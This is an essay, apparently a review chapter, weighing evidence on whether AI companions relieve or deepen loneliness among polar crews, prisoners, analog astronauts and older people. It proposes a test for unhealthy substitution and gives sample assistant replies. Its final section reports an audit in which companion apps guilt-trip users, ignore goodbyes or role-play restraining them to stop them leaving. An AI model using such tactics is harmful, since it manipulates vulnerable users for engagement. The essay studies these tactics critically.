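De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online volunteers to five groups for 15 minutes. Three groups chatted by text: one with an AI companion called Jessie, one with Jessie posing as a human, and one with another volunteer. The fourth group watched YouTube, and the fifth sat alone doing nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

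| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI companion posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another volunteer | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI companion and the human stranger reduced loneliness by almost the same amount. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the companion was on a par with a person and better than YouTube, but the groups were too small to establish either claim. Dividing each average change by its reported t statistic gives a rough standard error of about 1.8 points for the companion and 2.9 for the stranger. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about 7 points in the stranger's favour to 6 in the companion's. By the same method, the 95% interval for the companion's advantage over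 YouTube runs from about −1 to +8 points.

The companion's advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, at 11.7 points with an interval of about 7 to 17. The stranger was also someone doing a paid online task, so the experiment can't show how the companion compares with a friend.

### Feeling heard

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, and one could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and help with grammar. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and had hardly changed with the third chatbot.

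Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the analysis, feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation did.

Because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, the experiment is good evidence that a caring manner matters. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because people rated how heard they felt after the conversation, and someone who already felt better may have judged the chatbot more kindly. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports a further test in which neither distraction nor the chance to talk about oneself was enough to explain the benefit.

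### Relief that does not build up

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation, while a control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The analysis covered the people who completed all seven days, 314 with the companion and 362 without it.

Loneliness fell after each day's conversation, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. But it also fell by about 1.4 points a day over the week in the control group. The paper's estimates imply that loneliness before each conversation fell at almost the same rate in the companion group. People with a companion therefore seem to have started each day's conversation about as lonely as they would have been without the companion.

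The journal version calls these reductions "momentary", which seems right. Temporary relief can still help, especially for someone facing a long night alone. But a polar crew member who feels better after each evening's conversation may be no less lonely in October than in March.

De Freitas also reported that lonelier people benefited more, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a research seminar. Part of this may be regression to the mean. Also, someone who is barely lonely at the start can't become much less lonely.

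### Two or three weeks

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 students in their first term at university. Each student texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a short journal entry. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and texting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

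Two weeks may be long enough for a stranger to become a friend. Unlike the chatbot Sam, the other student can suggest lunch and bring a roommate along. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) similarly suggests that human peers may have an advantage because they can connect someone to a wider social network.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, an AI companion, or play word games such as Wordle. Both groups had to spend at least 10 minutes a day on their task for 21 days, and 155 people finished.

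The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. This is some evidence that ten minutes a day does no great harm, but the trial could have missed a modest effect. If loneliness scores had a typical standard deviation of about 10 points, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true difference of three points about half the time.

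The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. Replika may have made people more interested in seeing others, or left them wanting something it couldn't provide. Participants were not asked whose company they wanted.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), whereas lonelier people did not (0.03). People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better.

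These reports of better relationships call for some caution. People who saw Replika as more humanlike didn't score differently on the separate measure of social health. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger social effects, though the link was weaker than among Replika users, so some people may simply give higher ratings to everything. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not how humanlike people found it, so the trial can't show that seeing it as humanlike caused the effects.

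### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The trial compared different ways of using ChatGPT, and none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. Participants were less lonely on average by the end, but there was no group without a chatbot, so something else could have caused the improvement.

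By the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less, and show more dependence and problematic use. OpenAI also reports worse outcomes among people who tended to become more attached in relationships or who saw the chatbot as a friend.

Participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not an experiment. Suppose Tom and Ana start with the same loneliness score. In the second week, Tom's girlfriend leaves him, and he begins talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night, while Ana continues with three. Tom is lonelier at the end, but the breakup could explain both his loneliness and his heavier use. OpenAI describes these links as correlations, not causal effects.

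Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start helps only partly. If Tom is usually lonelier than Ana but filled in the first form after a good weekend, their starting scores will look equal. When his score returns to its usual level, researchers may attribute the rise to the chatbot. To find out whether long conversations do harm, they would have to randomly assign how long people chat, for example ten minutes a day for some and an hour for others.

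Participants also used the chatbot lightly, averaging about five minutes a day, and even the most active averaged less than 28. The average ElliQ user in New York, at 23 minutes a day, would have been among the heavier users in this trial. The trial therefore provides little evidence about an isolated person who talks to an assistant for six hours a day.

### Lonely people who look for chatbots

Tom's case involves reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Chatbot use may seem to make people lonely when loneliness actually leads them to use chatbots. This is a problem for most surveys of companion users.

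Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personalities. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The lower well-being may have come first, since people with few friends and a lot of distress are the most likely to want emotional support, although the title suggests that the companions caused it.

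An average across users could hide both benefits and harm. Researchers who grouped users of companion chatbots into seven profiles found that some had gained social confidence while others were at risk of further isolation. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but a small social network and problematic use helped predict it.

Comparing the same people before and after they start using a companion helps, but it doesn't rule out other causes of a change. Aalto University describes a study that compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by people who didn't use it. The Replika users' posts increasingly concerned relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In separate interviews with 18 users of AI companions, people often said they had turned to one during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup. If a man downloads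 Replika the week after his wife dies, his posts will probably become sadder whatever effect Replika has on him.

### A year of ordinary use

In the longest of these studies, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They wanted to test whether social chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later use. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. According to PsyPost, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, for example to chat or to get advice on life decisions.

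Surveys like these let researchers ask two questions. Among people who used chatbots equally in January, did those who felt more isolated use them more in May? And among people who felt equally isolated in January, did those who used chatbots more feel more isolated in May? If the answer is yes only to the first, lonely people are probably just seeking out chatbots. If it is yes to both, chatbots may also be making people lonelier.

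Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey. "Emotional isolation" here is a feeling, closer to loneliness than to having few contacts.

The result was different for a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that this kind of connection is more stable, so any change in it would probably be subtle. Alternatively, the link with emotional isolation may be partly due to chance, since it came from a single question.

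The abstract and both published accounts give the direction of these links but not their size, so they can't show whether a year of chatbot use might make someone noticeably lonelier or only shift an average slightly.

The order of events also doesn't prove a cause. Suppose a woman's closest friend starts a demanding job in March. By May the woman is talking to a chatbot more, and by September the friendship has faded and she feels isolated. Her chatbot use increased first, but the friend's job caused both changes. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and moves, but a slow loss of contact is harder to record. The surveys were also four months apart, so they would miss anything that came and went within a few weeks.

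Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Their study is still better evidence of long-term harm than a one-time survey, because it can help distinguish people who became lonelier after using a chatbot from people who were already lonely.

### How relief and harm can both be true

Chatbot use could make someone feel better in the short term but lonelier over a year. Loneliness pushes people to look for company, as hunger pushes them to look for food. If talking to a chatbot eases the feeling, the person may be less inclined to call a friend.

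Suppose a man starts each evening with a loneliness score of 50, and talking to a chatbot lowers it by six points until the next day. Because he calls his friends a little less, his starting score rises by half a point a week. After 12 weeks he starts the evening at 56, and the chatbot only brings him down to 50, his old starting score. A researcher who measured him before and after any conversation would find a six-point benefit, and the man would probably say the chatbot helps.

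These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this happens to many people. The short experiments and the year-long survey could also have different results because they studied different people and measured different things. If reverse causation explains the year-long result, chatbot use may do no long-term harm.

Using a chatbot can also lead to more human contact. In another study by Dunn and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The glaciologist at Concordia might likewise be more likely to ask the mechanic for a shelf if she first worked out how to ask with an assistant's help.

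### When there is nobody else to meet

Whether a chatbot helps or harms depends on what people would otherwise do with the time, as Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* Most people in these studies could have met someone, so using a chatbot may have replaced time with other people. That is much less likely for a prisoner alone in a cell at night.

The most relevant comparison for that prisoner in the 15-minute experiment is with the people who did nothing, over whom the chatbot users had their clearest advantage. But those volunteers knew they could leave when the time was up, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit would continue through weeks in solitary confinement. The Association for Psychological Science notes that it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people at all.

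In the same article, Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which a starving person should eat if there is nothing better. This advice suits someone with no other company better than it suits an old woman at home whose daughter would answer the phone. In the Tokyo trial, people with a robot kept up their social contacts over four weeks, but Folk and Dunn's results are a reason to check again after a year.

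Members of a polar crew can't meet anyone new, but they still have each other. Tappin raises the possibility that, once almost everyone uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy with one. This could happen quickly in a crew of twelve. If eight people spend their evenings talking to assistants in their cabins, the other four have fewer people to sit with, even if they never use an assistant. A study that looked only at users would miss the effect on those four.

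For some people, the larger risk may come after the isolation ends. A cook who confides in an assistant every night in July may be giving up very little, because his wife is asleep on another continent. By the time he goes home in November, he has spent nine months telling his worries to something that is always available and never needs comforting in return. If he keeps doing this at home, the assistant takes the place of conversations with his wife. None of these studies followed people after they left isolation, so they can't show how often the habit lasts.

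## When support becomes unhealthy substitution

The cook's evening conversations with his assistant take almost no time away from other people while he is in Antarctica, but at home they may take time away from his wife. Whether an assistant supports someone or replaces human company therefore depends on who else is around, as well as on what the conversations are about.

### What the four settings have in common

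An assistant answers at any hour, but in all four settings, isolated people can't choose when they talk to other people. That depends on winter, the rules of a simulation, a prison's rota or a care agency's timetable. The assistant's constant availability makes it attractive, and can also make people seem inconvenient by comparison.

The settings differ in how much human contact is available and who could provide more. A mechanic at Concordia has eleven people down the corridor, but nobody else can arrive before November. A man in solitary confinement has almost nobody, but the prison governor could allow him more contact the same day. An old woman at home can phone a neighbour, and her care agency could send someone more often.

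Crews have human company, so the main danger for them is that they choose the AI over it. Prisoners in solitary have little human contact left, so the main danger is that the prison replaces more of it with the AI. Old people at home face both dangers, and it can be hard to tell which came first. A daughter may visit less because her mother seems content with the device, while the mother talks to the device because her daughter visits less.

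### Hours of use and strength of attachment

Heavy use is the usual warning sign, but hours of use are a poor guide to harm. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) lists "over-engagement by vulnerable users" among the common concerns about AI companions for older adults, and a limit on hours would be easy to enforce. However, loneliness may lead to heavy use and not the other way round, as MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* points out.

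Even if heavy use made people lonelier on average, we could infer little from that about any one person. A prisoner who talks to a chatbot for six hours at night may lose sleep, but not time with other people. An old woman who talks to one for only twenty minutes a week could lose most of her human contact if her son used to call during those twenty minutes.

Counting only conversations held for companionship helps a little in identifying substitution. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* defines AI companionship as use intended to seek company, express feelings or get reassurance. That definition would leave out a prisoner's questions about kangaroos and bankruptcy, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would have listened to the people it does count.

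Attachment is also an unreliable measure of unhealthy substitution. Keefer and Rothschild found that attachment to belongings was associated with worse well-being in general, but not among people who felt insecure about their relationships. Substitution can happen with little attachment, as when a prison cuts a prisoner's visits because of a chatbot that he finds dull and hardly uses.

### Robert Sparrow's objection

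The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued for two decades that companion machines are the wrong answer to isolation. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* summarises the latest version, a paper called *Against Imaginary Friends*, which condemns the marketing of digital companions as a solution for loneliness. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, set out much of the reasoning earlier, for robots in aged care. Together the two works contain an argument with four premises:

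1. A companion may make someone feel less lonely, but the person is still isolated.
2. People need real friendship and care, and the feeling of having them is not enough.
3. The comfort depends on a false belief that the companion cares.
4. Companions will replace human contact, whatever their designers intend.

If all four are true, a companion deceives isolated people and leaves them with less of what they need. Jecker, Sparrow and colleagues (2024) take a more practical approach in *Digital Humans to Combat Loneliness and Social Isolation*, weighing the arguments for and against such companions and defending public health policies to address the concerns.

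In *AI chatbots are no substitute for human friends* (1News, 2026), Sparrow accepts that AI companions may reduce loneliness for some people, but says only relationships with real people can relieve isolation. That is true almost by definition. Sparrow adds that AI companions can't relieve "skin hunger", the craving for physical contact.

An assistant can still lead to human contact. The automated call that reached Chung Yun-hee during her hernia brought in a social worker. The premise also matters less if isolation without loneliness does little harm. The Canadian survey suggested this, but its respondents were far less isolated than a prisoner in solitary.

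Sparrow and Sparrow show that feelings are not enough by borrowing the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give someone a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it, because they want to have friends, not just believe that they do. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) applies the same standard to a future in which robots provide all the care that very old people receive. Sparrow judges this future by the objective elements of their welfare, not by how happy they feel, and considers it a dystopia.

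The thought experiment gives a good reason to prefer real care to simulated care, but it doesn't show that simulated care is worthless. Someone who would never move into Nozick's machine might still want relief for one bad night. In an essay excerpted in ISPR's *AI is about to solve loneliness. That’s a problem* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom wonders whether colleagues who reject artificial empathy outright lack empathy for the people it could help most. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, but if even some are accurate, the relief matters a great deal.

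Sparrow and Sparrow think the claim that a robot is better than nothing misrepresents the choice. People should be able to compare a robot with real alternatives, such as human care that costs more or lasts for fewer hours. This objection is strong for an old person at home but weak at Concordia, where no budget could bring a relative to visit in July. It is strongest in a prison, because the governor who says a chatbot is better than nothing is also the person denying the prisoner human company.

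Sparrow and Sparrow argue that people who feel cared for by a robot must be deluded, and that intending to delude them is wrong even if it makes them happy. Yet many users seem to know they are talking to a machine. Chatbot users interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real. In the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell among people whose companion did not pose as human.

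Such disclaimers don't rule out an illusion, because Sparrow and Sparrow allow for unconscious illusions. A person can know that a film is fiction and still cry at the end. Other users hold the false belief openly, such as Martha Lipham, who is fairly sure that her ElliQ loves her.

Sparrow and Sparrow also consider users who are not deluded. They compare these users' pleasure to that of having an interesting view from a window, and doubt that it would last. The week-long experiment gives this doubt some support, since the relief from each conversation had mostly gone by the next day. But a person in prolonged isolation, with few other pleasures, might still value brief relief every day.

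A user might also feel real affection for a machine without believing it is mutual. Nancy Jecker, who wrote the 2024 paper with Sparrow, had earlier defended such one-sided "e-friendship". Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, reply that a friend cares about the other's good for its own sake. In their view, current AI, unlike a person or a dog, has no good of its own, so nobody can sensibly be a friend to it. Anyone who thinks software could have interests will reject that premise.

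Lott and Hasselberger do allow that someone can enjoy an AI as they might enjoy a fictional character. A cook who treats his AI assistant this way isn't making a mistake, so the premise that users are under an illusion is false for him. Some users in every setting are under that illusion, and their number probably depends more on what designers have the assistant say about itself than on where the users live.

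Sparrow and Sparrow distinguish between robots that let the same staff provide better care and robots that let fewer staff look after the same residents. They expect the second, because staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Designers' good intentions would make little difference to a manager trying to balance a budget.

*Against Imaginary Friends* makes a stronger claim. In Monash University's summary, Sparrow says every interaction an older person has with a robot is one less opportunity to interact with a human. That can't be right in general, because older people who live alone spend over 79% of their waking time alone, according to a finding Sparrow and Sparrow cite. In a 16-hour day, that is more than twelve and a half hours when talking to an assistant need not replace time with another person.

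The worry that machines will replace home visits to save money has grown stronger since 2006. Sparrow and Sparrow doubted then that robots would be cheap enough to compete with badly paid care workers, and wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Robots that limited did not threaten home visits. But Anthony Niemiec has now kept his ElliQ for years, and it costs New York about as much per week as one hour of a care worker's time.

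Companies may also profit when AI replaces human contact. *LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) argues that such "friends" are hostile as well as harmful, because they work against the user's interests and serve a company that profits from people's social difficulties. This argument applies to a firm that charges prisoners by the minute, but hardly to a free model on a polar station's own computer, where nobody earns more from longer conversations.

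The objection is strongest in solitary confinement, where the prison controls the isolation, the chatbot and the visits. It is nearly as strong for old people at home when the same agency pays for the device and the care workers. Much of it fails for crews in Antarctica or a simulated Mars base, because they chose to go and no agency is withholding company to save money. Crew members still risk withdrawing from each other, which can happen without any deception.

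### A test with four questions

A general ban on AI companions would take relief away from people who lose nothing by using them. The test proposed below is meant to distinguish these people from those who do lose something. Nobody has tried it on real users or checked whether two assessors would give the same answers.

1. Does the person turn down reachable contact because of the assistant?
2. Has anyone who owes the person contact cut it back because the assistant is there?
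3. Does the person cope worse when the assistant is away than before they had it?
4. Would the person, thinking it over, endorse the pattern?

Someone who turns down company because of the assistant is substituting it for people. This is unhealthy if the person also copes worse without the assistant or, on reflection, doesn't want to live this way. If an institution cuts human contact it owes the person, the substitution is unhealthy even if neither condition is met, unless the person freely asked for less contact. Someone who has lost no human contact but copes badly without the assistant is dependent on it, which is a reason to prepare for outages but not to take the assistant away.

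**Turning down contact.** The isolation studies and the trials with older people give the strongest support for asking whether someone is turning down contact. Researchers measured contact directly with sensors at Concordia, and counted meetings and phone calls in the Tokyo trial. Folk and Dunn's year-long surveys are a reason to keep counting for longer. The early deployments provide examples of what to look for, such as Lipham's missed bingo night. A refusal isn't always a bad sign, since crew members can also see too much of each other.

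When others cut a person's human contact, the evidence is in institutions' records and budgets. Some jails have already replaced visits with tablets and video calls, and the prisoners' loss is clear without any special theory of attachment. Trials like the one in Seoul reveal little about this kind of substitution because both groups keep their human care throughout.

An assessor would have to count incidental human contact, not just visits meant as company. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that cleaners provide much of the human contact in care homes. When an old woman tells a cleaner where she wants her chair, another person takes her wishes seriously, which a machine that moved the chair would not do. The assessor should also compare what the person gets with what they are owed, not just with what they got last year. Comparing only with last year would miss the substitution when a council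 buys assistants instead of filling an empty care post, because no visits would have been cut.

**Coping without it.** The experiments on objects give a reason to ask whether a person can cope without the assistant, since students who had been made to doubt their relationships felt more anxious without their phones. That distress lasted minutes, and nobody has studied what happens when an isolated person loses an assistant after months of use. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, 2025) discusses two features that could make such a loss worse: companies can shut a companion down, and the relationship has no natural end. The paper's account of how such features lead to harm is openly speculative.

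A test for substitution has to compare how a person copes after losing the assistant with how they coped before they had it. Suppose a woman's loneliness score was 50 before she had an assistant and is 44 with it. If her score returns to 50 when the assistant breaks, she has lost only the relief it gave her. If it rises to 56, she may also have lost other support while she was using it. The rise could still have another cause, since loneliness can increase over a winter without any companion software, as it did at Concordia.

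Asking whether a person endorses their pattern of using the assistant adapts a proposal by Sparrow and Sparrow, who wanted older people to judge care robots through a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a representative group spends time on an issue, questions experts on both sides and then votes. For one person, a patient conversation would have to replace the poll. Someone would explain what the assistant is, who can read the transcripts and what human contact could be available instead. They would ask the question on an ordinary day, rather than right after a comforting chat.

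None of the trials can show that a user's endorsement makes a pattern of use good. The case for asking users whether they endorse it is moral. Long chatbot studies also give a practical reason, because momentary relief can hide a slow change that people notice only when they look back over several months. People's standards can also fall when nobody offers them anything better, as when prisoners are grateful for bad tablets.

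### Four people

The four people in this table are invented, and real answers would rarely be as clear.

| | Polar mechanic | Analog astronaut | Prisoner | Housebound widow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns down contact because of the assistant? | Yes, most dinners with the crew | No | No | No |
| Has anyone cut contact they owe because of it? | No | No | Yes, family visits | No |
| Copes worse without it than before? | Yes | No | Impossible to tell | Yes |
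| Endorses the pattern? | No | Yes | Not the loss of visits | Yes |
| Result | Unhealthy substitution by the user | Support | Substitution by the institution | Support, with dependence |

A station mechanic ate with the crew until June, when he began taking his plate to his cabin to talk to an AI assistant. When the station's computer failed for three days in August, he slept badly and still didn't come to dinner. He says he doesn't want to spend the rest of the winter like this. If he had started eating alone after a quarrel, before he ever used the assistant, the quarrel would be the problem to address. If he ate in his cabin only once a week, he would probably just be taking a break from the same eleven people.

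The astronaut is two months into a simulated Mars mission. She used to send her husband three lines about the food, but now the assistant asks her what he wanted to know in his last letter, and she writes a page. When the assistant is unavailable, she goes back to three lines, which is no worse than before. But if she let it compose whole letters from the mission log, her husband would be corresponding with software, and he might well object. The four questions cover only the user's side, so they would not reveal his objection.

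A prisoner had four family visits a month until his unit got tablets, and now he gets one visit a month. He talks to the tablet's chatbot every night and would hate to lose it, but nobody can tell how he would cope without it if he still had all four visits. The prison should restore the visits and let him keep the tablet, because taking it away would punish him for the prison's decision. The timing alone doesn't prove that the tablets were the reason for the cut. If the state reduced visits by the same amount in units without tablets, a staff shortage is more likely. If officials defend the cut by citing hours of chatbot use, that is strong evidence that the tablets were the reason.

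The widow resembles a Replika user whom Lott and Hasselberger quote, a man who found comfort in the app after most of his family had died and his friends had moved on. The agency still sends a care worker twice a week, and she always opens the door. But when her device was away for repair, she hardly ate for several days. She needs a spare device and someone to check on her when hers fails. She may also need more people, and some might be able to visit even though she has no living relatives. An agency can't treat her good result on the test as proof that two visits a week are enough.

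### A case the test leaves open

A 79-year-old retired schoolteacher, who uses a wheelchair, went to a lunch club by minibus every Wednesday. She stopped going in the spring because the conversation bored her, and at home the assistant would discuss Thucydides for as long as she liked. She still phones one old friend, and she was fine when the assistant was out of service for a week. She has thought carefully about her choice, knows that the assistant is software and would choose the same again.

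She has turned down available contact because of the assistant, but she copes without it and endorses what she is doing, so the test does not settle her case. By Sparrow's objective standard, she may be worse off whether or not she feels it, because eight people who would have noticed her absence no longer expect her. Someone who gives more weight to her own judgement would say she is entitled to prefer Thucydides to a dull lunch, just as she would be entitled to stay at home with a book.

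The choice could become harder to reverse than it looks now, because her friend is 83 and the club may give her seat on the minibus to someone else. That is a good reason to ask her again in six months. If she gives the same answers then, the disagreement will be about what makes a life go well, and more facts, such as the number of her phone calls, won't settle it.

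## How an assistant should behave with an isolated user

The four-question test applies to a pattern that takes months to form, but an assistant has to answer the message it has just received. When someone writes that they are lonely or in despair, chatbots tend to give stock advice such as "reach out to a friend" or "call this hotline". A cook at Concordia in July may have no free phone line, and his friends outside the crew are on another continent. A man in a solitary cell can't call anyone before morning. Such advice may harm either man, because it shows him that nobody designed the assistant for people in his position, and he may stop telling it anything.

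### Naming a person and a time

The four exchanges below are invented, and nobody has tested replies like these on isolated users. Each reply starts from the human contact available to the user.

A cook at a polar station tells an AI assistant late one evening that he hasn't had a proper conversation all week and can't see the point of July. The assistant replies, "Nobody new can get to you before November, so I won't tell you to go out and meet people. You said Paolo made you laugh on Sunday, and he's on breakfast with you at six. If you'd rather be left alone tomorrow, that's fine too."

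In a simulated Mars base, a volunteer receives a cold letter from her husband and writes to the assistant that she needs to phone him. The assistant replies, "You can't phone, and a message will take twenty minutes to reach him. You could write the angry version here tonight and decide in the morning what to send. Mei is on shift until eleven, if you want to tell someone who knows you."

A prisoner in solitary confinement writes at three in the morning that the walls are closer than they were yesterday. The assistant answers: "Staff can read what you write here. The nurse comes round at seven. I'd tell her about the walls, because she can examine you and I can't. The phones come on at nine. Until then you can keep writing to me, about this or something else."

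On a Saturday, an 84-year-old woman tells her AI assistant that nobody has rung and she supposes they are all busy. It replies, "Your son usually rings on Sundays at five, so that's tomorrow. Would you like to ring him today instead, or shall we do the crossword?"

The assistant should make such a suggestion once and drop it if the user isn't interested. Keefer's experiments suggest that reminding a user of a relative can backfire if the user already doubts that relative. A cook who hears about Paolo every night will also start to feel that the assistant is trying to manage them.

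To write replies like these, an assistant needs facts that no general model has. Before the first conversation, whoever runs the service should enter who is on site, who can act in an emergency, when the phones work, who can read the transcripts and when the isolation is due to end. This takes an afternoon for a station with twelve people. An ordinary chatbot opened over Starlink won't have this information, so it should first ask questions such as "Who is there with you tonight?" before it gives advice or a phone number.

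### Warmth without need

An assistant should tell the truth about being software and should never claim to need the user. It can still be warm, and warmth mattered a good deal in the 15-minute experiments on loneliness. A warm remark can be about the user, such as "You kept that generator running on four hours' sleep." The assistant should not say "I missed you today," which is a claim about itself and gives the user a reason to feel guilty about having been with other people.

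The guilt can become a burden. An old woman who believes that her assistant gets lonely, for example, may feel that she has to look after it. In a review of humanlike chatbots and mental health, Monteith (2026) warns that a chatbot can demand attention and emotional support, and that users who can't meet these demands may find this stressful.

Some likely users don't want an assistant to simulate feelings. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025) interviewed three astronauts and twelve spaceflight experts, most of whom preferred a neutral, logical assistant, especially in an emergency. One engineer said it would feel wrong if the assistant read his heart rate and then spoke to him in a calming voice. Other interviewees valued social cues, and the same engineer said some people would love a joke every five minutes while others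 want military-style instructions. The interviews were mainly about tasks such as spacewalks, so they are weaker evidence about what people want when they are distressed months into a mission.

Older people also want to control how a companion behaves. Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, reports on focus groups with 17 people in London and a week of home use by eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants saw some value in the robot, but their acceptance depended on being able to control it, and they worried about privacy and about robots replacing human contact. So the user should choose the assistant's tone and whether it may speak first, but whatever the settings, the assistant should answer honestly when asked if it is a person.

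### Quarrels heard from one side

The assistant has heard about the joke at dinner only from the glaciologist at Concordia, so it shouldn't call the French mechanic a bully or explain his motives. It could write, "I only know this from you, and neither of us knows what he said. Who at the table speaks French?" It also shouldn't bring up the equipment he moved three weeks ago unless she does.

This neutrality has limits. If she reports a threat, an assault or repeated sexual remarks, staying neutral would leave her to deal with it alone. The assistant should then help her write down what happened and when, and tell her who can act, including someone off the station in case the station leader is part of the problem. It still doesn't need to decide who is telling the truth.

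If the mechanic uses the same system, the operator has to keep the two sets of notes separate. If the assistant hinted even once to either person what the other had said, it would no longer be useful to anyone on the crew, and it might start a worse quarrel than the one about the shelf.

### Who can read the conversation

An assistant should tell users who can read the conversation before it asks them anything personal, because a warning is no use after they have confided something. It should say specifically who has access, rather than make a general promise to take privacy seriously. For example, a crew member needs to know that the station's IT manager can open the logs but the doctor can't. If nobody has given the assistant this information, it should say so and advise the user to assume that others can read everything.

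Such warnings will make some people say less. Smith reports 34 behavioural problems among 208 crew members over 89 space shuttle missions, and notes that the true number is probably higher because some astronauts don't report their problems to the ground. Typing to a program at least keeps crewmates from overhearing, but it leaves a record, which whispering usually doesn't, so someone who feels safe because the cabin is quiet may be mistaken.

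### Letting people leave

The end of a conversation matters more for isolated people than for most users, because they often leave to see someone. Commercial companion apps frequently try to keep them from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps and classified the replies. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. They made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or role-played physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

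The rate of manipulative replies in five of the six apps ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so an app can evidently do without them. A language model wrote the users' messages in this audit, but the replies came from the real apps. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, which suggests that the tactics were part of the apps' ordinary behaviour and didn't depend on a long relationship.

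These tactics keep people chatting, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but the added time was less than a minute and a half.

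Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained part of the effect of the pushier ones. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people carried on after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

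Companies may have little reason to drop the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" message. In a further experiment, it had no significant effect on how inclined people were to quit the app or warn others about it. Messages that expressed neediness or tried to restrain the user made people more inclined to do both.

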